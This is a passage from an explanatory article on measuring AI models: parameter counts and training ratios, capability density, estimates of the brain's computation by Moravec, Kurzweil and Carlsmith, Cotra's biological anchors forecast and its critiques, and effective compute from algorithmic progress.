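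They traced the disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to how the 2020 experiments treated short runs. Training software usually makes smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further. Kaplan's team planned all their runs to be the same length and used readings from partway through as the results for shorter runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Many of their models were also small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

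The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects millions of users also cares about the cost of running the model, so a small model trained on far more text than the rule suggests can be the better choice. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes this shift toward smaller models trained on more text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's smaller Llama 3 model at about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

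| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | 15.5 trillion | 15 (480 per active parameter) |

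The Chinchilla rule of thumb recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Kimi K2, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, falls a little short of that if all 1 trillion of its parameters are counted, but has about 24 times the recommended amount if only the 32 billion parameters it uses to process each token are counted.

### What can change while the count stays the same

With mixture-of-experts models, it is no longer obvious which number to call the size. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, from September 2026, as having 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in a separate memory. Of the 552 billion, 8 billion are active while the model processes input and 16 billion while it generates output. Its size could fairly be given as 8, 16, 552 or 748 billion parameters.

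Developers also choose how many bits to use for each parameter, which a parameter count doesn't show. SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3's weights in a 4-bit format. K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but if GPT-3's weights take the usual 16 bits each, K3 has only about four times as many bits. Experiments that Li cites suggest that a model stores only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which is within the range estimated for the strength of a synapse. That may partly explain why developers can round weights so heavily.

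Developers also improve finished models without adding parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Models trained this way often learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 model. R1 is the same size as V3 but scores about twice as high on a set of school math competition problems.

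Letting a model reason for longer can change its result even on a test designed to track size. When Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code with Li's original scoring, the test estimated that xAI's Grok 4.20 had 110 billion parameters when it answered directly and 540 billion when it reasoned first. But Grok 4.20 is an extreme case. Across 30 models that Li tested both ways, reasoning raised factual recall by only 2.3 percentage points on average. Li's explanation is that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it already stores but can't create new ones.

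### Capability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure how much ability developers get from each parameter. It uses a family of reference models to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's test scores. This number is the model's effective size, and dividing it by the model's actual size gives its capability density. A 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

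Among 29 open models, the highest density on record rose by about 0.7% a day, doubling every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B, released four months earlier. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the team later extended the study to 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months.

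Over those 26 months, a 3.5-month doubling time multiplies density about 170 times. That is probably an overestimate. The reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective size of a strong model is extrapolated far beyond the data. Small models are also more likely to be tuned to the tests, and some of the researchers develop MiniCPM. Benjamin and Lawrence call the study "very suspect", though they left their reasons for a later post. Li gives an example of much slower growth, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. If those models are three years apart, density doubles about every 11 months.

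Xiao and colleagues credit these gains to better designs, training algorithms and data. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's outputs, seems a less likely explanation. When the team compared compressed models with their originals, the compressed ones usually had lower density. Halving a model's size by compression typically left it with the ability of a model less than half as large.

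Small models have been quickly catching up with much larger, older ones. Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, which limits them to some tens of billions of parameters, matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that the real gap may be somewhat longer because small open models are more often tuned to particular tests.

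Newer models can also outperform larger ones from the same developer. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* places DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash among the four strongest large open models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro isn't among them, although it has 1.6 trillion parameters, about three times as many as Flash's main network. The final version of V4 Pro came out only a month before Flash.

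### Facts take up room

Li's results on factual knowledge don't fit the densing law. If the number of facts a model stores per parameter were growing as fast as the law implies, a model of fixed size should gain about 1.3 percentage points a month on Li's obscure questions. Across 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, the gain was about 0.1 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence, who strongly criticized much of Li's paper, tried several ways to overturn this result and failed.

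Li ran the same analysis on published scores from other tests. The table gives the share of the variation in models' scores that size accounts for, and how fast scores rose among models of the same size.

| Test | What it asks for | Share explained by size | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | solving graduate-level science problems | 52% | 2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions in many subjects | 69% | 0.8 points |
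| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 71% | 0.6 points |
| SimpleQA | recalling short facts | 90% | 0.03 points |
| Li's questions | recalling obscure facts | 91% | 0.1 points |

The SimpleQA row covers only ten models, but the pattern is plausible. A model can solve a physics problem from general principles, which better training can teach more efficiently, but it has to memorize the year an obscure college opened. Picking one year out of about 500 takes nine bits. At two to four bits per parameter, the date alone takes up between two and five parameters, however good the training is.

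Among mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count explains 67% of the differences in factual knowledge, compared with 41% for the active parameter count. This makes sense because a fact can be stored in an expert that the model rarely uses.

### Two models the size of a brain

People have twice announced a language model with about as many parameters as the brain has synapses. In 2022 a Chinese team presented *BaGuaLu*, a system for training very large models on a Sunway supercomputer with more than 37 million processor cores. The South China Morning Post reported that the team had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, the first to rival the number of synapses in the brain.

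The researchers themselves claimed less. In their abstract, they reported a speed of over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for models with 14.5 trillion parameters and said the system "has the capability to train" one with 174 trillion. They gave no training time, loss or test score for either.

A rough calculation suggests that a full training run was unlikely. If the larger model used one in 27 of its parameters for each token, as Kimi K3 does, and trained on as much text as Kimi K2, training would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 19 years at the reported speed. A barely trained model is close to useless, however large it is. BaGuaLu showed that a supercomputer can hold a brain-sized model, which was an engineering achievement, but it is not evidence of what such a model can do.

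The other brain-sized model never existed. In August 2021, *Wired* quoted Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, who said after talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and wouldn't be ready for several years. A technology writer based a popular article on this claim the next month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon denied the figure at an online event, and the writer published a correction in April 2022. The writer recounts the episode with some regret in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*.

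Despite the correction, charts comparing GPT-3 with an enormous GPT-4 drew millions of views after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Altman called the charts' parameter count for GPT-4 "complete bullshit" in a January 2023 interview, as Futurism reported. An unconfirmed estimate puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3, while the charts showed nearly 600 times as many. GPT-4 was still a great improvement on GPT-3, so the charts overstated how much extra size such an improvement needed.

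### Why the largest models are growing again

Fortune (2023) reported that a month after GPT-4's release, Altman said the era of giant models was ending and OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. Companies did improve their models through better data and reinforcement learning, among other methods, but they also kept building giant ones. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes Chinese developers moving further into very large models, helped by lower costs and eager investors. The largest open models of 2026 have several times as many parameters as those of 2024.

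These companies can follow Chinchilla and still build larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow together, so a developer with more compute should increase both. Mixture-of-experts designs also reduce the compute a larger model needs. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model, reports that Moonshot found that adding experts consistently lowered the loss at a fixed amount of compute. K2 therefore has 384 experts, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3. Both models use only eight at a time, so K2's extra parameters improve the model while adding almost no arithmetic per token.

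Size also predicts ability very well when developers hold everything else fixed. Li cites a 2023 study of the BLOOM models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. In that study, size accounted for 98% of the differences in recall of rare facts.

Moonshot defended K3's size by saying that "more parameters mean a higher ceiling for its capabilities" (quoted in People's Daily Online, *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model*, 2026). That is a fair summary of the evidence if "ceiling" means an upper limit, which a model may not reach. K3 itself is poor evidence for the claim because Moonshot also changed the model's design and training. According to the Kimi model card, those changes improved scaling efficiency by about 2.5 times over K2, on top of the 2.8-fold increase in parameters.

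A parameter count is most useful for ranking models from the same family and period. Engineers can also use it to work out how much memory a model needs, and it roughly indicates how many facts the model knows. On Li's questions, models ten times larger are about 15 percentage points more accurate. The count is a poor guide to reasoning, where a year of better methods can make up for a large difference in size. This limits its use in comparisons with the brain, because language models passed people in factual knowledge years ago.

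## Matching the brain's computation

Counting arithmetic operations instead of parameters avoids the problems that idle experts and reused weights cause. An idle parameter adds nothing to the total, and a weight that an image network uses a million times on one picture adds a million multiplications.

Another argument comes from the theory of computation, which holds that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. If the brain's abilities come from processing information, then some number of ordinary operations per second should be enough to reproduce them, whatever the cells are doing chemically. Chip makers publish their chips' speeds in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), so a forecaster who knew the brain's figure could work out when machines would reach it. That figure is hard to get because the brain doesn't work in floating-point operations.

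### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from a piece of nervous tissue that engineers could already partly imitate. The retina, a thin layer of cells at the back of the eye, sends its results to the brain along about a million fibers. Each fiber reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take 1 million × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. (An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties.)

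Moravec estimated the brain's computation by scaling up the retina's by volume. By his figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would have multiplied the retina's computation by only 1,000, giving 10¹² operations per second.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used chess as a rough check. He noted that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, analyzed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

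In 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec didn't expect anyone to spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine that did what any person could do, so he estimated when the hardware would cost about $1,000. By extending the trend in computer prices, he arrived at the 2020s.

In an exchange between Moravec and Hanson (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the field should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. If the power of a typical researcher's computer determined how fast AI advanced, doing so would speed up progress. It is a good question because a forecast based on hardware alone leaves out the ideas those other researchers might have had.

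In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a higher figure by counting connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by around 2023. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second for reproducing what each brain region does and 10¹⁹ for simulating the complexities of every neuron and connection.

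Kurzweil argued that errors of this size hardly matter to a forecast. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every year, a thousandfold error moves the forecast date by only ten years. The argument works as long as the doubling continues.

Kurzweil agreed that hardware wasn't enough, and expected advances in brain scanning to show engineers how to write the software. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he argued understanding of the brain was growing fast but never compared its pace with that of hardware, so his argument doesn't show that the software would arrive on time.

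### Carlsmith's four methods

The most careful estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compared the question to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know of is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, you might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but you wouldn't learn the smallest number that would do. It also isn't clear what it would mean to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Carlsmith similarly looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do what the brain does, and the minimum could be much lower.

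Carlsmith put the most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model how brain cells signal to each other. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith estimated that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

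A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, this also takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought that learning probably fits in the same range, partly because it is usually slower than signaling. The brain also uses slower chemical signals, cells other than neurons and local electric fields. These may matter a lot to how people think, but Carlsmith expected them to add little to the computation because they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary signals.

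The strongest evidence for a much higher figure was Beniaguev and colleagues' 10-million-parameter network that imitates a single rat neuron. Running one such network for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, at two FLOP per parameter a thousand times a second, would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With Spieler and colleagues' later network of 8,000 parameters, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10¹⁷ for the cortex alone. This evidence now suggests a figure just above Carlsmith's range, although human neurons seem to be harder to imitate than rat neurons.

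Other considerations suggest lower figures. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so it may be unnecessary to model each one. Evolution also couldn't redesign the brain from scratch, as an engineer could, so the brain may use more computation than its tasks require. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones.

The functional method generalizes what Moravec did. It finds a part of the brain whose job a machine can do, then scales up the machine's computing requirement to the whole brain. Carlsmith pointed out that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need something like 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The factor for scaling up to the whole brain could be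 from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one goes by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Moravec's figure then gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and the networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from the visual cortex. A program that sorts photographs into categories uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people recognize about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith then assumed that people do this with 1% of the visual cortex, which is 1% to 10% of the brain, and that a program as good as a person would need 100 times as much computation. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions widen the range to 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith called these assumptions "very made-up" and gave the method less weight.

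The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts. A perfect computer that used the same power and erased one bit per FLOP could do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This ceiling falls to about 10²¹ if each FLOP erases eight bits, and to about 10¹⁹ if the computer multiplies the way current chips do. The ceiling isn't a strict limit on what the brain does, because in theory a computer can do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Still, some of the experts were quite confident that matching the brain takes far less computation than the ceiling allows.

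Finally, the communication method estimates the brain's computation from how fast it moves information, assuming that a well-designed computer balances moving data and calculating with it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves data no faster than the V100, a graphics chip of the time that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with top supercomputers and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith checked neither.

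| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concluded that a computer would plausibly need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to do tasks as well as the brain, and that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. Carlsmith put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

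### What the figure leaves out

All of this assumes that someone has the right software, which may be very hard to create. Carlsmith also assumed that the computer has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its processors busy, which is often untrue of real machines. Ten V100 chips together perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s but hold at most 320 gigabytes. Moravec, allowing one byte per synapse, estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, about 300 times as much. Carlsmith also mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so the program recomputed the simulated brain's wiring at every step.

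Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one. At five tokens a second, roughly a person's reading speed, that is 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Even at 100 tokens a second, K3 would be near the bottom of his range, yet it can do some work that takes an expert a week or more. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith, because he estimated how much computation would be enough, not the minimum needed, and the brain also has to see and move. But it does mean that a machine can do some kinds of intellectual work at expert level with far less computation than a whole brain seems to use.

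### Turning the brain's speed into a training requirement

Running a model takes much less computation than training it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to process one picture but took a billion times as much, 10¹⁹ FLOP, to train. By 2020, computers that could run a brain-sized model already existed, so forecasters needed to know when someone could afford to train one.

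Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to answer this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra split the question into how much training compute transformative AI would take with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it.

Cotra used six biological anchors, which are estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI based on some feature of brains or evolution. The simplest, the human lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain does as a person grows from infancy to peak productivity, which takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP.

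Carlsmith's plausible range alone puts the computation of a human lifetime anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3 Opus. Whether training these models took more computation than a human lifetime therefore depends on which estimate of the brain's computation one uses.

Cotra raised the 10²⁴ figure to 10²⁷, partly because AI systems needed far more experience than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Human technology also usually costs a thousand to 100,000 times more to make than its natural counterpart, and babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution. Cotra then reasoned that if a cheap training run could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. Ruling out the cheapest possibilities raised the median to 10²⁸.

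Three more anchors start from the size of neural network that would match the brain. For these, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model does in a "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centered it on 10¹⁶, ten times the estimate for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. P is the number of parameters. Cotra put it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses in the brain, based on the usual ratio of computation to parameters in neural networks. K and α are constants estimated from machine-learning theory and experiments, and K × P^α is the number of pieces of experience the model must learn from.

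H is the length of one such piece, which Cotra called the effective horizon. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A customer service model may have a short horizon, because someone can usually judge a reply before the call ends. Learning a profession may have a long one. The horizon can be shorter than the task. For example, games of Dota 2 last about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played strongly after training with a horizon of about two minutes.

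Cotra was very unsure about the horizon and made three anchors, with typical horizons of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. The middle anchor comes to roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 3 × 10⁴ seconds × 10¹⁴ pieces of experience, or 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits the report with popularizing the idea of "time horizons". But Cotra's horizon describes how a model learns, not how long a task it can complete once trained.

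The genome anchor uses the same formula with a much smaller P. Human DNA holds about 750 million bytes and specifies how to build a brain, so perhaps a model needs only about 750 million parameters. With a horizon of several years, this gives about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra was skeptical, because a mouse's genome is about the same size. Also, if genome size determined the training cost, training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person does should have cost only about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had done it.

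The last anchor is the total computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolution. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm that does about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
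|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | no figure | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgment. If we add them up starting with the anchor that requires the least compute, we reach half the total within the medium-horizon anchor. The halfway point stays there without the lifetime and evolution anchors, so these two most unusual estimates have little effect on the middle of the forecast.

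### From a requirement to a date

To turn these requirements into a date, Cotra extended three trends, which Epoch AI summarizes in a guide to the report. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen a millionfold. Better methods halve the compute required for a task every two to three years, up to a limit that varies by anchor. After 2025, developers double their spending on the largest training run every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

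Cotra's combined forecast gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

While all three trends continue, the compute available to a developer, counting better methods, grows tenfold about every two and a half years. A tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s therefore shifts the date implied by the lifetime anchor by about two and a half years. It shifts the dates implied by the neural network anchors by about five years, because a model that does more computation is also likely to have more parameters and so to need more training data. Switching from the short horizon to the long one multiplies the requirement by 10⁷, which adds more than 17 years.

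So the brain's speed, which Carlsmith studied most carefully, isn't the largest source of uncertainty. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a forecaster changed some of the inputs in Cotra's code and got a median of 2030 or earlier for artificial general intelligence.

### Objections to the whole approach

*AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022) is a reading list of the many summaries, critiques and replies that had appeared by July 2022. Two of the critiques challenge the method rather than particular numbers.

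In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways, so you can learn almost nothing about the amount one needs from the amount the other needs. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. How much compute AI needs depends on how good its designers' methods are, not on any feature of the brain. If we know only that the amount lies between the computation in one human childhood and the computation in all of evolution, it could be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

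Supporters reply that Cotra never assumed AI would work like a brain. Carlsmith's figures also don't depend on the brain doing anything like a FLOP. The neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, take only the model's speed from biology and the rest from experience with neural networks. Cotra also started from 2020 methods and allowed for steady improvement.

Cotra and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how methods will improve. Cotra treated the improvement as a trend with a limit, while Yudkowsky expected new ideas to change how much a given amount of compute can do, in ways nobody could predict from a trend. If Yudkowsky is right, averaging Cotra's anchors doesn't help. Averaging works when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but the anchors are rival theories, and they could all be wrong.

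Yudkowsky also objected to the method's record. In a dialogue from the essay, recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a character representing Open Philanthropy says that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050, and offers this as a sign that the method is stable. Yudkowsky answers that two years before AI arrives, people will still be publishing such estimates that put it 30 years away.

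In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, called the report the most informative forecast of transformative AI. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms but argued that the method is still useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. Evolution produced human intelligence wastefully, with enormous populations and much luck in which animals survived, so an engineer with as much compute should do at least as well. Cotra estimated a roughly 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough.

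That limit is uncertain. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the 10⁴¹ figure covers only the animals' nervous systems. Rerunning evolution would also mean simulating their environment, which could take far more computation. In *Revisiting the evolution anchor* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt recalculated the upper bound for the animals' computation as 2 × 10⁴⁰, a fifth of Cotra's figure, but this doesn't settle how much the environment would add. Even a sound upper limit can make a very late date for AI unlikely without ruling out an early one, so it doesn't rebut Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

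The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the forecast, despite all its biology, depends on a few assumed trends. The size of those trends supports the objection. In the 25 years after 2025, Cotra's rates would make computation about 1,000 times cheaper, and spending could rise several thousandfold unless it reached its limit first. Better methods could reduce the computation needed by another factor of a few hundred, also up to a limit. Together these trends could contribute up to nine orders of magnitude, while Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation spans four. A modest change in any of these rates, continued for decades, would move the forecast date by years.

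Every long-range forecast has to assume that some trends continue. Cotra published the model's code, so critics can substitute their own assumptions. The trends are the easiest part to check, because prices and spending can be observed every year. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a forecaster compared some of Cotra's inputs with the answers that participants in a large forecasting tournament gave to the same questions. The tournament had no question about how much compute transformative AI would have taken with the methods of 2020, which the forecaster calls a very important driver of the model's results. This is the input that came from biology, and nobody could observe it.

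## Effective compute: counting better methods as extra computation

Cotra asked how many FLOP transformative AI would take with the methods of 2020, and then let the methods improve. That only works if there is a way to convert better methods into an amount of computation. Effective compute does this with a simple formula:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The multiplier is how many times more FLOP the methods of some reference date would have needed to produce an equally good model. An effective compute figure therefore needs a reference date, just as an inflation-adjusted price needs a base year.

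To measure the multiplier, researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much compute the old and new methods need to reach it. Suppose two labs take 2024 as their reference date. Lab A trains a model with 2024 methods and 10²⁶ FLOP, so its multiplier is 1. Lab B uses only 10²⁵ FLOP but has better methods. In small training runs, its methods need 10²² FLOP to reach the same loss that 2024 methods reach with 10²³. Lab B's multiplier is therefore 10 and its effective compute is 10²⁵ × 10 = 10²⁶ FLOP, so the two labs' models should be about equally capable. This assumes that a multiplier measured at 10²² FLOP still holds in a run a thousand times larger, which is doubtful.

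Growth in the two factors also multiplies. If a lab's training compute grows fourfold in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made the first well-known measurement of this kind in modern AI. They trained image classifiers released after AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, mostly using public code, and counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, would have given only an 11-fold gain over the same period.

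Other tasks gave different rates. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years. OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 system with a fifth of the compute two months after the original, although that was one team improving its own work.

The factor of 44 depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the same calculation would have given 30. The method also needs an older system as a baseline, so it misses the progress that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown thought their figure was probably too low for that reason.

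They then combined the two trends. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and methods became 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of the paper more speculative.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a doubling time of about nine months for image classifiers, nearly twice as fast as the earlier study's rate. They attribute part of the difference to the earlier study measuring progress at AlexNet's accuracy, and say that a higher bar would have given a faster rate.

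### Language models

Retraining a decade of language models at full size would cost too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a statistical approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected scores for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on test text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection. They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss, but let the "effective" numbers of parameters and training tokens each grow by a constant percentage a year, even if the real numbers stayed the same. The growth rate that best fitted the scores was their estimate of progress in methods.

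The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At similar rates, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over those years, so effective compute, which combines the two gains, grew about 22 billion-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, nearly three-fifths of that growth came from more compute and the rest from better methods.

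Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000-fold figure. They found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and warned that some improvements work only at large scale.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the study, later reviewed the published estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The 2024 study wrongly assumed that every lab had equally good methods on any given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. Small samples can also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a trend gives a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Ho guesses that the rate, counting training of every kind, is about tenfold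 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

### Where the gains come from

An efficiency gain of tenfold a year looks suspicious when you compare actual models. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet V3 is recognizably the same sort of network, with a mixture-of-experts design and some other refinements. Ho suspected that the rest of the gains came from better training data and a few improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

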